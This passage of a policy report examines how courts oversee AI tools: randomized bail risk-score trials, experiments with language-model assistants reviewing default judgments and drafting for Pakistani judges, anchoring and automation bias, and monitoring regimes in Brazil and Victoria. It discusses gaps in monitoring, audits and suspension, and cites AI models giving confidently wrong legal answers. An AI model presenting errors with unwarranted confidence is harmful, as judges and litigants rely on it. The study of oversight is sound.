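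### Dane County's randomised trial

All of Kentucky's judges had the tool, so Stevenson and Albright had to compare periods and groups. A trial in Dane County, Wisconsin, instead randomized whether the person setting bail saw a risk score. It covered cases from mid-2017 to the end of 2019. Bail was set by court commissioners, judicial officers who conduct the first hearing after an arrest, although some of the publications call them judges.

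The score was the Public Safety Assessment (PSA), which uses age and criminal history to estimate the risk that a defendant will miss a court date, commit a new crime or commit a new violent crime. A local formula turns these estimates into a recommendation. In Dane County, the formula recommended either cash bail or a signature bond, which lets the defendant go without paying.

*Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues, 2025) reports that AI recommendations did not make bail decisions more accurate. In the October 2024 version of the analysis, which covers 1,891 first arrests from an interim portion of the data, commissioners departed from the recommendation in about 30% of cases when they did not see it and about 25% when they did. When they saw a recommendation of cash bail, they rejected it in 162 of 335 cases, almost half.

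These commissioners did not defer to the tool. But when Ben-Michael and colleagues analyzed the overrides separately, they found no sign that seeing the recommendation made commissioners better at releasing the right people against its advice. The rate of wrong decisions was about the same with and without the score. A decision counted as wrong if the commissioner imposed cash bail on someone who would have behaved without it, or released someone who then missed court or committed a crime. Nobody can observe how a person given cash bail would have behaved on a signature bond, so the trial shows whether the score changed the error rate, but not the rate itself.

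Following the PSA every time would have produced more unnecessary cash bail than the commissioners' decisions did, especially for non-white defendants. So would following Llama 3, an open language model to which the researchers gave the same information. Keeping a human decision-maker therefore protected some defendants from a harsher tool, although the commissioners would have given much the same protection without the tool.

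The final results are consistent with this. *Randomized Control Trial Evaluation of the Implementation of the PSA-DMF* (Griffin, Danser and colleagues, 2024), a summary for the county, reports that the score shifted decisions modestly. For defendants who scored 5 out of 6 for new crime, the share of signature bonds fell from 58% to 45%. New crime hardly differed, at 28% of cases with the score and 27% without, and missed court dates, days in jail and racial fairness did not change significantly.

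Griffin and colleagues think the result was partly due to the score itself, because defendants with high scores missed court only a little more often than those with low ones. They also estimate that bail would change the behaviour of only about 5% of defendants. Even perfect use of this score could not have improved results much, so the trial is weak evidence of what happens when a judge reviews accurate advice.

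*Triage Score* (Imai, Shin and colleagues, 2026) analysed 9,855 cases from a sister trial in Utah, where judges decided on paper files without a hearing. These judges tended to be harsher than the recommendations. When the recommendation was release without bail, judges who saw it imposed cash bail about 72% of the time, and judges who did not see it did so about 80% of the time. Dane County's commissioners, using the same score, were mostly more lenient when they departed from its recommendations, though each place has its own formula for turning the score into a recommendation. A count of overrides alone is therefore weak evidence of whether reviewers are catching errors.

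In Catalonia, prison staff disagree with the risk tool RisCanvi only 3.2% of the time, according to figures that Agudo and colleagues cite, although only about two in ten of the prisoners it rates as high-risk go on to reoffend. The staff see the tool's rating first and then confirm or change it. This probably encourages agreement, whereas in a bail hearing the decision-maker hears arguments from both sides before deciding.

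### Experiments with language models

A reviewer has more to check in a language model's output than in a score. *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments* (Worledge, Bensouda Koraichi and colleagues, 2026) is the closest test of output review in a court task. A default judgment is a ruling for the plaintiff because the defendant never responded. Each year, the Superior Court of Los Angeles sends its staff up to 30,000 requests for default judgments in debt cases. Its attorneys spend about four minutes on each, checking more than a dozen legal requirements.

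Judges have too little time to catch the errors by checking each output. Researchers audited 188 cases in which a court had granted judgment and found that 4% had defects that should have prevented judgment, 10% should have led to a smaller award, and 32% needed amended papers. No AI was involved in these mistakes, so a tool's errors have to be compared with those a court already makes.

The team then built a tool that recommends whether a case meets each requirement and shows the passages it relied on. Sixty-six law students took an 80-minute training session and reviewed cases, some with the tool and some without, with up to ten minutes per case. The students with the tool judged the average requirement correctly about 5 percentage points more often and worked 26% faster. The results for defective cases were also encouraging:

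| What the defect should have led to | Caught without the tool | Caught with the tool |
|---|---|---|
| Refusal of the judgment | 8 of 11 (73%) | 9 of 11 (82%) |
| A smaller award | 11 of 18 (61%) | 17 of 18 (94%) |
| Amended papers | 38 of 44 (86%) | 39 of 44 (89%) |

Outside the middle row, the difference is a single case. Both groups caught only three of six defects on another measure, whether the plaintiff had proved each transfer of the debt.

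Students who used the tool caught most of its mistakes, but they also followed some wrong recommendations on points that students without the tool had judged correctly. This is the most harmful form of automation bias, because the tool caused errors that people would otherwise have avoided. The gains from correct recommendations outweighed these losses.

The tool alone was right between 87% and 98% of the time, depending on the requirement. Adding a human reviewer usually improved accuracy by one to three percentage points, which could be due to chance, and accuracy fell slightly for one requirement. For the date of last payment, which determines whether the plaintiff sued too late, the tool scored 87% alone and 88% with a reviewer. Reviewers generally caught most of the tool's mistakes, but since accuracy rose so little, they seem to have also overturned some of its correct recommendations.

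The largest experiment with real judges, *Courts of Tomorrow* (Mehmood, Goessmann and Ash, 2026), randomised 1,559 trial judges in Pakistan, about half of the country's total. An AI assistant called JudgeGPT and training in how to use it went to 1,197 judges, 180 received the assistant and a general course on law and technology, and 182 took only the general course. JudgeGPT searches about 129,000 Pakistani judgments and statutes and footnotes the passages it uses. Pakistan's Supreme Court has told judges to verify JudgeGPT's references.

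Districts with more judges who had both the tool and the specific training resolved more cases. At the median level of exposure, the increase was about 1,848 cases a year, or 6.3%. Appeals fell slightly, and the quality of written opinions rose slightly, according to a language model that compared each judge's opinions from before and after. In a blind review, two Pakistani lawyers agreed with the model's choice about 71% of the time, nearly as often as they agreed with each other.

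This is good evidence that the assistant did not cause an obvious decline. It is weaker evidence that the judges caught its errors, because Mehmood and colleagues measured use, resolved cases, appeals and writing, but did not count missed errors. A party can appeal only if it notices a problem and has the money to pursue it. The judges also submitted the opinions themselves, as part of the course.

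Two comparisons of judges with AI models complicate output review's assumption that the judge is usually right when the judge and the tool disagree. In *Judge AI* (2026), Posner and Saran gave OpenAI's GPT-4o a simulated war crimes appeal that an earlier study had given to 31 US federal judges. The model followed precedent regardless of how sympathetically the materials portrayed the defendant, whereas the portrayal swayed the judges. In a different experiment, reported in the follow-up *Silicon Formalism* (2026), GPT-5 reached the legally correct result in every run, while judges did so 52% of the time.

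Neither study had judges review the model's work, and both used stylised problems with a known legal answer. A judge may have good reason to depart from a strict rule to do justice in an unusual case, but such experiments count that as a mistake. Still, on questions of this kind, a judge who overrules a model could easily replace a correct answer with a wrong one.

The first of these comparisons is also a reason to be cautious about using students as stand-ins for judges. Law students who worked on the same case ignored the defendant's appeal to sympathy, as GPT-4o did. If students and judges differ on that, they may also differ in how they treat an AI tool's advice. Worledge and colleagues note that court staff have far more experience with default judgments than the participants in their trial, which they present as a proof of concept.

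### Banks on the judge as overseer

The EU's AI Act requires institutions that deploy high-risk systems to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. The simplest way for a court to comply is to assign it to the judge who uses the system. For tools that support judicial decisions, this judge-in-the-loop reviews each output and decides whether to override it, disregard it or defer to it. In *Judges-in-the-loop?*, Banks (2026) assesses the duties, skills, motives and biases that judges bring to this role and concludes that the task is too big for them alone.

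A judge's duty is to decide the case at hand. Overseeing a system also means looking for patterns across other judges' cases, which a judge has no reason to study and may not have access to.

Judges can recognise a misread precedent, but legal training does not help them notice when a tool like OxRec gives a wrong risk score.

Judges have reason to check carefully, because they sign the decision and a higher court may reverse it. Heavy caseloads discourage careful checking, however. A judge who adopts a drafting tool to save an hour, then spends an hour verifying the draft, has saved no time. Williams cites the term "verification-value paradox" for this problem.

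Kentucky's unequal overrides show the danger of selective adherence. Another bias is anchoring, the tendency to stay close to the first figure or answer one sees. Thomson Reuters describes a study in which anchoring, framing and other biases influenced the decisions of 167 US federal magistrate judges. A draft that a judge reads before forming a view is an obvious anchor.

Banks would still give judges a role in oversight, but not this case-by-case one. *From human-in-the-loop to institutional oversight* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion and proposes dedicated oversight bodies, partly because judges may lack full control over the systems they use.

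### Are judges better at this than other people?

A judge might object that these arguments underrate judges, who spend their careers weighing unreliable sources, such as witnesses who lie or misremember, experts who favour the side that pays them, and lawyers who leave out cases that hurt their side. Judges must also give reasons for their decisions, so an unsupported conclusion should be hard to justify in writing. If a judge still misses an error, the losing party can point it out, as the defendants' lawyers did in the CorMedix case.

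The objection is partly right. The commissioners in Dane County and the judges in Utah readily disagreed with a recommendation many people would expect them to follow. A judge who knows that a tool invents citations can look each one up, which is an ordinary legal skill.

AI output lacks the usual signs of unreliability. A judge assessing a witness knows which side called them and can listen to the cross-examination, but a language model tends to write correct and incorrect passages in the same assured style. *Can Legal AI Know When It Is Wrong?* (2026) reports high-confidence error rates of 31.7% for Meta AI, 15.0% for Perplexity and 6.7% for ChatGPT in a test on Indian law. Meta AI's self-rated confidence averaged 9.1 out of 10, and its high-confidence errors often came from applying a rule that legislators had since amended.

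The duty to give reasons protects the parties best when the judge works out the reasons. But a drafting tool can supply the reasons along with the conclusion, which troubled the appeal judges in Chubut. Reasons also do little to expose an omission, since a draft that leaves out a precedent will leave it out of the reasons too.

Opposing lawyers are a valuable check, but many cases have none. In the Los Angeles court's debt cases, only 6% of defendants respond, according to Worledge and colleagues. Default cases are attractive candidates for AI assistance because they are repetitive, but nobody else is likely to correct the judge in them.

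### Forming a view first

A reviewer who decides before seeing the AI's answer cannot anchor on it. Agudo and colleagues tested this in two online experiments with laypeople. In the first, 150 people in Spain read witness statements in three criminal cases and rated each defendant's probability of guilt as low, medium or high. A supposed AI system also rated each case, and its rating was wrong in the third. Half the participants judged each case before seeing the AI's rating, and half saw the AI's rating first.

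In the third case, 66% of those who judged before seeing the AI's wrong rating gave the correct one, compared with 37% of those who saw it first. The advantage shrank once the first group had also seen the AI's rating and been asked to confirm or change their own. In the end, 43% of them had the correct answer, compared with 34% of the other group, a difference that could be due to chance.

Only 25 of the 150 participants accepted the AI's mistake, while 58 gave the right answer and 67 settled on "medium". A wrong recommendation can therefore do damage even when the reviewer rejects it, by making a clear case look doubtful. A judge might respond the same way to a confident but mistaken draft.

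The second experiment had 260 Spanish-speaking participants and nine cases. When the witnesses pointed to innocence and the AI to guilt, participants who judged the case before seeing the AI's rating put the probability of guilt at 18 out of 100 on average, compared with 28 for those who saw the rating first.

Judging first can make people less accurate when the AI is right. In the first experiment, 63% of those who saw correct ratings first judged both of those cases correctly, compared with 35% of those who judged unaided. Judging first therefore makes most sense where a wrong output would be serious and the judge can decide competently without help.

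A judge could note a provisional outcome and the main authorities before opening an AI draft. The judge should probably also have to explain any change from that note, because the benefit faded in the first experiment. Agudo and colleagues did not test this requirement. The method is of little use for transcripts and translations, since nobody forms a view of what a witness said before hearing it. To check those, the reviewer needs the recording or the original text.

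### Links to sources

A reviewer can check a claim much faster if one click opens the passage behind it. The Los Angeles tool provides such links. Before writing its recommendation, it extracts quotations and tables that bear on a requirement, looks for each of them in the court file, and discards any it cannot find. The reviewer should therefore never see a quotation that the language model invented.

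The tool reduced errors most where the reviewer would otherwise have had to search through many pages. Students with the tool made 62% fewer errors about how much was owed when the original lender wrote off the debt, 48% fewer about the debtor's address and 47% fewer about the date of last payment. But the comparison group had neither recommendations nor links, so the trial cannot show how much of the improvement came from the links.

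Other research makes it plausible that the links mattered. Worledge and colleagues cite studies in which free-form explanations made people rely more on wrong recommendations, while explanations that let people verify the answer reduced that reliance. They also cite an experiment in which 206 law students reviewed legal complaints. AI highlighting cut their review time by 30% with no measured loss of quality, while AI summaries alone improved neither speed nor quality.

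A link leads only to what the tool found, so a fixed list of questions is more useful for catching omissions. The Los Angeles tool has to answer every requirement separately, so missing evidence appears as "not satisfied", whereas a summary could leave the gap unmentioned. The students without the tool had the same list, and Worledge and colleagues think this may be one reason those students rejected more defective cases than the court had. A court could use such a checklist for any routine task with known requirements, with or without AI. A checklist is harder to write for a novel legal question because it is hard to know what to ask.

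### Time

None of these experiments randomised how long reviewers had, so the case for a minimum time rests on indirect evidence. The Los Angeles court had not refused any of just over 90 randomly sampled default requests, although six had defects that should have prevented judgment. The students working without AI caught most such defects. They had up to ten minutes instead of about four, but they also had the checklist and knew they were taking part in a study.

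Ten thousand reviews take about 667 hours at four minutes each and 1,667 hours at ten. If a court sets aside 667 hours but its policy assumes reviews careful enough to take ten minutes each, some of the promised review will not happen.

In *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI*, Faas, Kerstan and colleagues (2025) describe the effects of such time pressure in four small workshops unrelated to law. They asked psychologists and computer scientists to check an AI system's grading of 82 exam answers in 20 minutes, or about 15 seconds per answer. Many participants tried to check every answer and found this ineffective and frustrating. They were happier when they focused on borderline answers or on the system's known weaknesses.

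A court could check a few difficult outputs thoroughly and the rest more lightly. To do this, it needs to know where the tool tends to fail, and Williams found that information missing. Until a court has it, lighter checks may miss errors, and parties in apparently routine cases bear most of that risk.

### Training

The Pakistani experiment offers the best evidence on training, because only some of the judges with JudgeGPT took a course that taught them to use it. This course consisted of six 90-minute lectures over three weeks, with practical assignments on checking sources and spotting invented citations. It led judges to use the tool about four times as much as those who took the general course. It also led them to ask for more help with improving text and summarising, and to ask fewer open-ended legal questions, according to Mehmood and colleagues.

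This probably reduces errors, since a judge can easily see whether a tool has spoiled a paragraph the judge wrote, while verifying an answer to an open legal question takes research. But the experiment did not test whether trained judges spot more mistakes in the answers they get. Greater use also means more outputs to check. If a judge's error rate per output halves but the number of outputs quadruples, twice as many errors get through.

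There is less evidence that warnings about automation bias work. The experiments described above changed the order of work, the tool or the course, and did not test a warning alone. Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires providers of high-risk systems to enable overseers to be aware of the bias, a provision analysed by Laux and Ruschemeier in *Automation Bias in the AI Act*. But a judge who knows about the bias may still fail to resist it when busy.

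People may learn more from encountering AI errors than from being warned about them. *Can Legal AI Know When It Is Wrong?* reports a survey of 380 Indian law students in which those who had met fabricated citations several times rated their own checking at 4.2 out of 5 on average, compared with 2.8 for those who never had. The survey doesn't show whether these encounters led students to check more, because students who check more will also find more fabrications. Courts could test this by training some judges on drafts with planted errors, then comparing how many mistakes they and untrained judges catch.

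## Who inside the court system should do the monitoring?

The court administration should take charge of monitoring, because it chooses the AI systems and can see how they perform across many cases, whereas judges see only their own. But it needs technical staff to take the measurements, judges to say what counts as a legal error, and providers to disclose what they have changed. Brazil's binding rules require such an arrangement, but many of its courts do not yet follow them. In the Australian state of Victoria, a public review found several committees dealing with AI but no clear chain of responsibility.

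### Brazil's binding rules

Brazil's National Council of Justice (CNJ) supervises the administration of nearly all the country's courts. The main exception is the Supreme Federal Court, which runs the AI system MARIA. The CNJ's *Resolution No. 615/2025*, from March 2025, sets out what a court must do with an AI system from planning to retirement. It gave courts twelve months to bring their existing systems into compliance.

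Most of the duties fall on the court that develops or buys the system. Article 12 requires it to appoint people or an internal committee to monitor the system, study reports on it and recommend improvements. Under Article 39, the court must also publish the system's costs, its intended and actual results, and the names of those responsible, so a clerk or lawyer who finds a fault can look up whom to tell.

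### Classifying the risk

A court has to decide how risky a system is, preferably while still testing it. Article 10 bans some uses, including predictions of reoffending used to justify a judicial decision. A Brazilian court therefore could not rely on a tool like COMPAS or OxRec at sentencing.

An annex sorts the permitted uses into high-risk and low-risk. Assessing evidence and drawing conclusions about how the law applies to particular facts are high-risk. Transcribing hearings, summarising documents and removing names are low-risk, as is drafting text if a judge supervises and finalises it.

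Drafting tools are hard to classify under this scheme because a draft judgment applies the law to particular facts, which suggests high risk, but a judge finalises it, which suggests low risk. The court that wants the tool decides how to classify it, and it has a strong incentive to choose low risk because Articles 19 and 20 forbid courts to use privately developed language models for high-risk purposes. If a court classed a drafting tool based on Google's Gemini as high-risk, it could no longer use Gemini for that tool.

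The courts' own classifications fit this incentive. CNJ's *Mapeamento de Projetos e Iniciativas de Inteligência Artificial no Poder Judiciário Nacional* (2025) surveyed 157 AI projects in 43 state, federal and labour courts. The courts classed 108 projects as low-risk and six as high-risk, and had not yet assessed 40. They put one project in a "medium-risk" class that the resolution does not contain. Because only six projects were classed as high-risk, at least 50 of the 56 that generate text, such as draft orders and judgments, were not. Many of these choices may be correct, because the annex expressly treats supervised drafting as low-risk. But low-risk systems need only a periodic review, while high-risk systems need regular audits, continuous monitoring and an impact assessment.

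### Registration and continuing assessment

The court then enters the system in Sinapses, the national register, which is also the CNJ's platform for storing, testing, sharing and auditing AI models. It must register a low-risk system before putting it into use and a high-risk system before development begins. It must also update the registration of a high-risk system for each new phase or significant version. The CNJ must publish a list of the systems on its website, with a plain description and the risk class of each.

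A high-risk system also needs an algorithmic impact assessment, which analyzes how the system affects people's fundamental rights and how the court can prevent harm. Under Article 14, this is a continuing process with audits, reviews and corrections. The bar, prosecutors and public defenders should take part where possible, and the court must publish the findings on Sinapses.

The continuing part matters because an assessment made before launch cannot show later drift. However, a drafting tool classed as low-risk does not need an impact assessment, so only the periodic review would be likely to detect drift.

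### Recording AI use that the judge does not disclose

Judges in Brazil may choose whether to mention in a decision that generative AI helped draft it. Either way, Article 19 requires the court's internal system to record the use automatically for statistics, monitoring and audits. This is a sensible compromise because judges don't have to make a public statement that could distract from the reasons for the decision, and the administration can still find the affected cases if the tool turns out to be faulty.

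However, the record may not have enough detail to trace a fault. Article 19 requires a note that the judge used AI, but not what the tool produced. Article 21 requires electronic case systems to display the AI models in use, their versions and the date of the last update. If a court overwrites this list with each update, nobody can later tell which version was running when a judge drafted a decision. The court should keep the old lists or, better, record the version in each log entry. Article 13 is stricter for high-risk systems, requiring automatic records that the court can use to evaluate accuracy and detect discriminatory results.

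Private chatbot accounts are a bigger gap because the court's system cannot automatically log what someone types into them. Article 19 lets judges and staff take out their own subscriptions if the court offers no suitable tool, subject to conditions such as training and the protection of confidential data. In place of automatic logs, the resolution requires judges and managers to report such use periodically to the local judicial oversight office, which passes the information to a national committee.

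That committee's minutes from December 2025, CNJ's *Ata n. 2429823* (2025), record that 28% of courts had no automatic log of AI use in judicial decisions and 23% did not record it specifically. In 20%, people used personal accounts, free or paid. A court with these gaps cannot reliably say how many of its decisions AI helped to draft or identify them.

### Audits and suspension

The resolution asks the committee to define standard audit protocols, so that every system is audited before use and periodically afterwards, "whenever possible". According to CNJ's *Ata n. 2349177* (2025), the group on risk and audits explained at the committee's first working meeting that it wanted to give each court a protocol for its own analysis and did not intend to validate the courts' systems itself.

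This respects the courts' autonomy and spares the committee work it has no staff to do. But if the team that built a tool fills in the protocol, it is assessing itself rather than being audited. The courts' technical staff developed 99 of the 157 surveyed projects without outside partners, so this problem is probably common. Courts could address it cheaply by auditing each other's systems.

CNJ's *Nota Técnica n. 2635739* (June 2026), which gives guidance on hidden instructions and similar attacks, leaves protocols for security testing to be defined later. It recommends that Sinapses record, among other things, whether each system processes outside documents, which tests it has undergone and how the court would respond to an incident. The note also warns that very short tests can create a false sense of security, and that human review may become a formality without logs, links to sources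 and similar aids, especially in courts with many cases.

When someone finds a discriminatory bias, Article 8 calls for corrective measures, which can include suspending, correcting or abandoning the system. If the bias cannot be removed, the court must discontinue the system, cancel its project registration and write a report explaining why.

Article 8 is strict about systems that cannot be fixed but vague about the earlier steps. It doesn't specify how large a disparity counts as bias, who orders the suspension or how quickly, and it allows a suspension to be "immediate or scheduled". It might not have made the Dutch probation service pause OxRec any sooner. A court that wants to be able to stop a tool quickly should name the official who can do so and decide in advance how staff will work without it.

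### The 72-hour notice

Article 42 requires courts to report adverse events to the national committee within 72 hours of identifying them. The notice must describe the incident, its causes and the corrective measures. The committee reviews it and may recommend further action.

An adverse event is an incident that harms the operation of the system, data security or the delivery of services. The definition does not mention bias. It probably covers a transcription tool that garbles the speech of one group of witnesses, because the court is then delivering a worse service, but the court has to make that argument against itself within three days. The duty to report is obvious if the same tool breaks down for an afternoon. The CNJ could remove the doubt by adding discriminatory results to the definition.

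The deadline also starts only when the court identifies the event, so a court that does not monitor its systems may never have anything to report. Three days is often too short to establish a cause. The Dutch inspectorate had to compare the software closely with published formulas to explain what was wrong with OxRec. A Brazilian court in that position could send only a preliminary notice, but this would still be useful if other courts run the same tool. The article neither mentions nor prevents follow-up notices.

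### The National Committee

The Judiciary National Artificial Intelligence Committee receives these notices. It can change a system's risk class, order an impact assessment, demand audits and set deadlines for correcting violations. It has no disciplinary powers and must pass serious matters on to the competent authority. It must also publish an annual report with the results of audits, monitoring and impact assessments, and recommendations for fixing the faults they revealed.

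The committee originally had 14 full members. Members from the CNJ, the courts and the judges' training schools could speak and vote, while those from the bar, the prosecution service, the public defenders and civil society could only speak. CNJ's *Resolução nº 674* (2026) amended Article 15 in March 2026, but only to raise the number of CNJ councillors from two to three, one of whom must be the councillor in charge of personal data. CNJ's *Portaria Presidência nº 166* (2026), the committee's internal rules of April 2026, confirms that the outside members still cannot vote. They can petition the committee for an audit, and its president can ask them to prepare a matter for decision, with a voting member as reviewer.

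These internal rules make it harder to raise a system's risk class than to lower it. Raising it takes an absolute majority of all voting members, while lowering it takes only a simple majority of those present. If six of eleven voting members attend, the minimum for a meeting, four of them could move a drafting tool from high-risk to low-risk, but all six would have to agree to move it the other way. The rule protects courts from new duties that a thinly attended meeting might impose. It also strengthens the bias towards low risk that begins when courts classify their own systems.

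The members are unpaid and keep their regular jobs. Even a quick look at each of the 157 projects once a year would mean about three a week. The CNJ now also supplies AI. Ferreira (2026) reports in *CNJ lança plataforma de inteligência artificial para identificação de litigância abusiva* that in June 2026 the CNJ launched Atalaia, a national tool that helps judges spot patterns of abusive and mass litigation. The committee advises the CNJ, so it would be overseeing its own parent body's system.

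### What Brazilian courts have carried out

The survey is the best evidence of the courts' progress. They answered it between 6 and 18 November 2025, according to the companion report, CNJ's *Inteligência Artificial no Poder Judiciário Nacional* (2025). The answers are self-reported. The courts also still had about four months to adapt existing systems, so gaps at that time were not necessarily violations.

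| Measure | Result among 157 projects |
|---|---|
| In regular use | 92 |
| Registered in Sinapses | 51 |
| No intention to register | 21 |
| Fully compliant with the resolution, according to the court | 56 |
| Algorithmic impact assessment available | 2 |
| Performance indicators with regular tracking | 32 |
| No formal performance indicators | 48 |
| Public performance reports | 13 |
| No performance reports | 70 |

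At least 41 of the 92 systems in use were missing from the register, even if every registered project was already in regular use. Courts were regularly tracking the performance of at most 32 of the 92. The December minutes give a slightly higher figure of 55 registered projects but still describe the courts' engagement with Sinapses as low.

One reason may be that Sinapses was built mainly for sharing models, which is of little use to a court that has bought a commercial product. Courts said registration was incompatible or did not apply for 24 projects. The committee therefore plans a "Sinapses 2.0" that would collect documents on both purchased and in-house systems and on how each court governs its AI. Courts would update it continuously instead of answering yearly surveys. The project had a technical team and a budget in December 2025.

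Only one surveyed project had been discontinued. A court in Rio de Janeiro had merged it into another tool after testing it successfully, so it was not suspended for bias. The committee has published minutes and guidance, but no annual report, audit results or 72-hour notices appear to be public. Courts may have sent notices that the CNJ did not publish, since Article 42 does not require publication. However, the CNJ decision approving its guidance on hidden instructions, *Nota Técnica 0004183-33.2026.2.00.0000* (2026), relied on courts' news releases for its examples from Pará and the Superior Court of Justice.

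Brazil has shown that a national body can write detailed duties and find out within two weeks which systems its courts are running, but it is not yet clear whether these duties lead courts to find and correct faults.

### Victoria's unclear chain of responsibility

Victoria starts from the opposite position, with many bodies and few rules. The heads of its courts and of its main tribunal, the Victorian Civil and Administrative Tribunal (VCAT), each control the business of their own institution. A separate public body, Court Services Victoria, provides the courts' and VCAT's technology. Its governing board, the Courts Council, is made up of those heads and some independent members.

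*Governance to support AI innovation*, a chapter of the Victorian Law Reform Commission's 2026 report, describes how Victorian courts and tribunals have dealt with AI. The Supreme Court uses a digital strategy committee, the County Court a technology committee, VCAT an AI committee and the Coroners Court an informal group. Court Services Victoria added a working group of 17 members, mostly from information technology and business transformation.

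The Commission found that this working group had little seniority and limited decision-making power. It was also unclear how the group fitted in with the courts' own committees. The County Court, the Magistrates' Court and VCAT had each piloted AI transcription separately. If one of those tools handled a regional accent badly, the court would hold the transcripts and Court Services Victoria might manage the technology, but nobody would clearly be responsible for comparing results across the three institutions.

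Victoria's information commissioner advised making the head of the organisation accountable and warned against leaving the responsibility to the IT department. This is good advice, because only someone senior can suspend a tool that people have come to rely on. The Commission was not aware of any AI policy in force at the courts, VCAT or Court Services Victoria. The Victorian government's guideline on generative AI for its own staff does not apply to the courts.

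### What the Commission proposed

The Victorian Law Reform Commission's *Recommendations* include eight on governance. The main one is that the Courts Council should set up a technology and innovation committee with judges, experts from several fields and members from every jurisdiction. The committee would report on AI risks and advise the Council on purchases and possible uses. It would have published terms of reference and its own secretariat. The head of each court would still be responsible for carrying out the Council's recommendations, so the committee could not switch a system off.

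Victoria had a similar committee until April 2024. The Courts Council's Strategic and Innovative Projects Committee, chaired by the Chief Justice, included judges and outside experts and advised on technology. Court Services Victoria said it was dissolved because of financial constraints after the pandemic. Monitoring is easy to cut because a court saves the money immediately and may not notice the missed errors for years. A new committee would need a budget that does not depend on whether anything has recently gone wrong.

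Each head of jurisdiction should also appoint a judge or tribunal member to lead on technology. The Commission wants these judicial leads to have enough time out of court for the job and suggests they sit on the committee, which would correct the working group's lack of judges. However, the recommendation describes their task as supporting "AI development and innovation". People whose success depends on introducing new tools may be slow to recommend stopping one, so someone else should have the final say on suspensions.

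The Commission's third proposal is a public inventory of AI tools, which Court Services Victoria would coordinate and update every year. It would list all AI tools that the courts develop, buy or make available to judges and staff, including transcription and legal research tools, but not each time a judge uses one. Representatives of the Supreme Court argued that courts need not disclose AI in administrative processes. The Commission preferred full disclosure for now, because public trust in AI is low in Australia.

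Finally, Court Services Victoria should develop an assurance framework, a set of questions for deciding whether a use of AI is acceptable and what safeguards it needs. It would be based on a framework that the Victorian government began piloting in 2025. Users of the pilot framework describe how they intend to use AI, then rate the likelihood and consequences of various risks. If any risk is still medium or higher after the planned safeguards, a more detailed assessment follows. The Commission would add questions about court-specific matters such as judicial independence and the right to challenge a decision. One of the Commission's questions is whether trade secrets or the system's complexity could prevent monitoring later, which a court should know before it signs a contract.

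The court would repeat the assessment at each new stage of the project, whenever something important changes, and periodically after launch. For medium and high risks, it would also consult the people likely to be affected. Replacing the language model in a drafting tool should count as an important change even if the judge sees the same screen.

The Commission decided against a list of high-risk or prohibited uses like Brazil's because it expected such a list to become outdated quickly. It acknowledged that risk ratings depend on interpretation and can differ between users. Brazil's difficulty with drafting tools suggests that a list does not remove this problem. Still, a list makes some decisions easy, and a court under pressure to save time cannot justify a use that is clearly banned. A short list of banned and always-high-risk uses, with rated questions for everything else, would probably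 work better than either method alone.

### What Victoria has adopted since

Parliament received the Commission's report in February 2026. In May, the Supreme Court of Victoria issued a practice note for court users and guidelines for judges. Hall & Wilcox's *Supreme Court of Victoria issues AI guidelines for court users* describes them as strongly adopting the Commission's principles and recommendations. The County Court then issued its own practice note and judicial guidelines, also informed by the report, according to Hall & Wilcox's *County Court of Victoria issues guidance on the use of AI*.

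These documents give guidance on using AI in a case, but they do not assign anyone to measure how a court's own systems perform. There is no public sign yet that the Courts Council has created the committee or that Court Services Victoria has published the register. Court Services Victoria was already considering a technology committee when the Commission wrote its report. The working group had also begun to apply the government's pilot framework to Microsoft Copilot, though VCAT's representatives said that nobody had yet tested the framework in detail.

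Courts understandably start with guidelines, which they can issue quickly and at little cost, while a committee and a register need staff every year. But guidelines mostly support output review, which is weakest at finding the patterns that monitoring is meant to detect.

### Connecticut, Arizona and Singapore

According to the Victorian Law Reform Commission's own comparison, other court systems already use parts of what it proposed. Connecticut's judicial branch publishes an annual list on its website of all the AI systems it uses, except minimal-risk functions inside other products, such as autocomplete in email. This exception keeps the list readable, but the branch has to notice when an update makes one of these functions more powerful. The branch also sorts its systems into risk categories and has its own AI committee.

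Arizona's approach is closer to a set of instructions for staff. The courts' administrative director keeps a list that sorts generative AI tools into four groups: approved for all purposes, approved only for public content, approved only for tests and similar non-production use, and prohibited. A clerk can use the list to see whether a confidential file may go into a particular tool. The list is less informative about quality, since a tool can be safe for confidential data and still invent precedents. The director could make the list more useful by adding the date of each tool's last test and the tasks the test covered.

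Singapore has put a senior judge in charge of transformation and innovation. This judge sits on several committees that run the courts' operations and reports regularly to the Chief Justice, while a chief transformation and innovation officer works on the administrative side. Pairing a judge with an administrator avoids the gap in Victoria between those who understand the cases and those who manage the technology. But like the leads proposed in Victoria, the judge's role is mainly to introduce new things.

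A court could combine Connecticut's list for the public, Arizona's list for staff, and a senior judge with direct access to the head of the court. None of them measures errors, so the court would still need people to do that.

### Dividing the work

The division of monitoring work below draws on Brazil's rules, the gaps in Victoria and the limits of what a judge can notice case by case.

| Task | Who is responsible | What others contribute |
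|---|---|---|
| Checking an output before use in a case | Judge, with clerks | Administration provides time, training and access to the sources |
| Classifying risk, and repeating this after changes | Court administration | Judges describe how they really use the tool; technical staff explain how it works |
| Keeping logs and a history of versions | Technical staff | Provider announces updates in advance |
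| Measuring performance across cases | Technical staff | Judges or experienced clerks decide which differences are legal errors |
| Suspending a system | A named senior official | Technical staff can disconnect it in an emergency; judges can stop using it at any time |
| Repairing a fault | Provider, or the court's developers | Technical staff test the repair before the system returns |
| Notifying other courts and updating the register | Court administration | Provider says which other customers have the same version |
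| Auditing | People who neither built the system nor use it daily | Everyone else gives them access |

Measuring performance requires the closest cooperation between judges and technical staff. A technician can count how often judges edit a draft, but cannot tell whether an edit corrected a legal mistake or only improved the style. A judge can tell, but may not know how to draw a fair sample of cases. Brazil's Superior Court of Justice (STJ) has a commission where both groups meet. According to STJ's *Ata da Reunião da Comissão de Tecnologia da Informação* (2026), the commission's members are three of the court's judges, and the heads of IT and of the court's AI office attended its May 2026 meeting.

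The provider should not be the only one to evaluate its product, because it has a commercial interest in good results and knows the local law and cases less well than the court. But the provider knows when the model changes, so the contract should require it to give advance notice of updates, access to logs and prompt warnings about faults found elsewhere. A court that builds its own tool, as most do in Brazil, also takes on the provider's duties and should have different staff develop and test the tool.

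One named official, rather than a committee, should have the power to suspend an AI system. A committee that meets once a month can decide whether to reinstate a system, but a faulty tool could affect thousands of cases before the committee met to suspend it. If stopping the tool would disrupt hearings, the official can at first restrict it to tasks the fault does not affect.

### The cost for small courts

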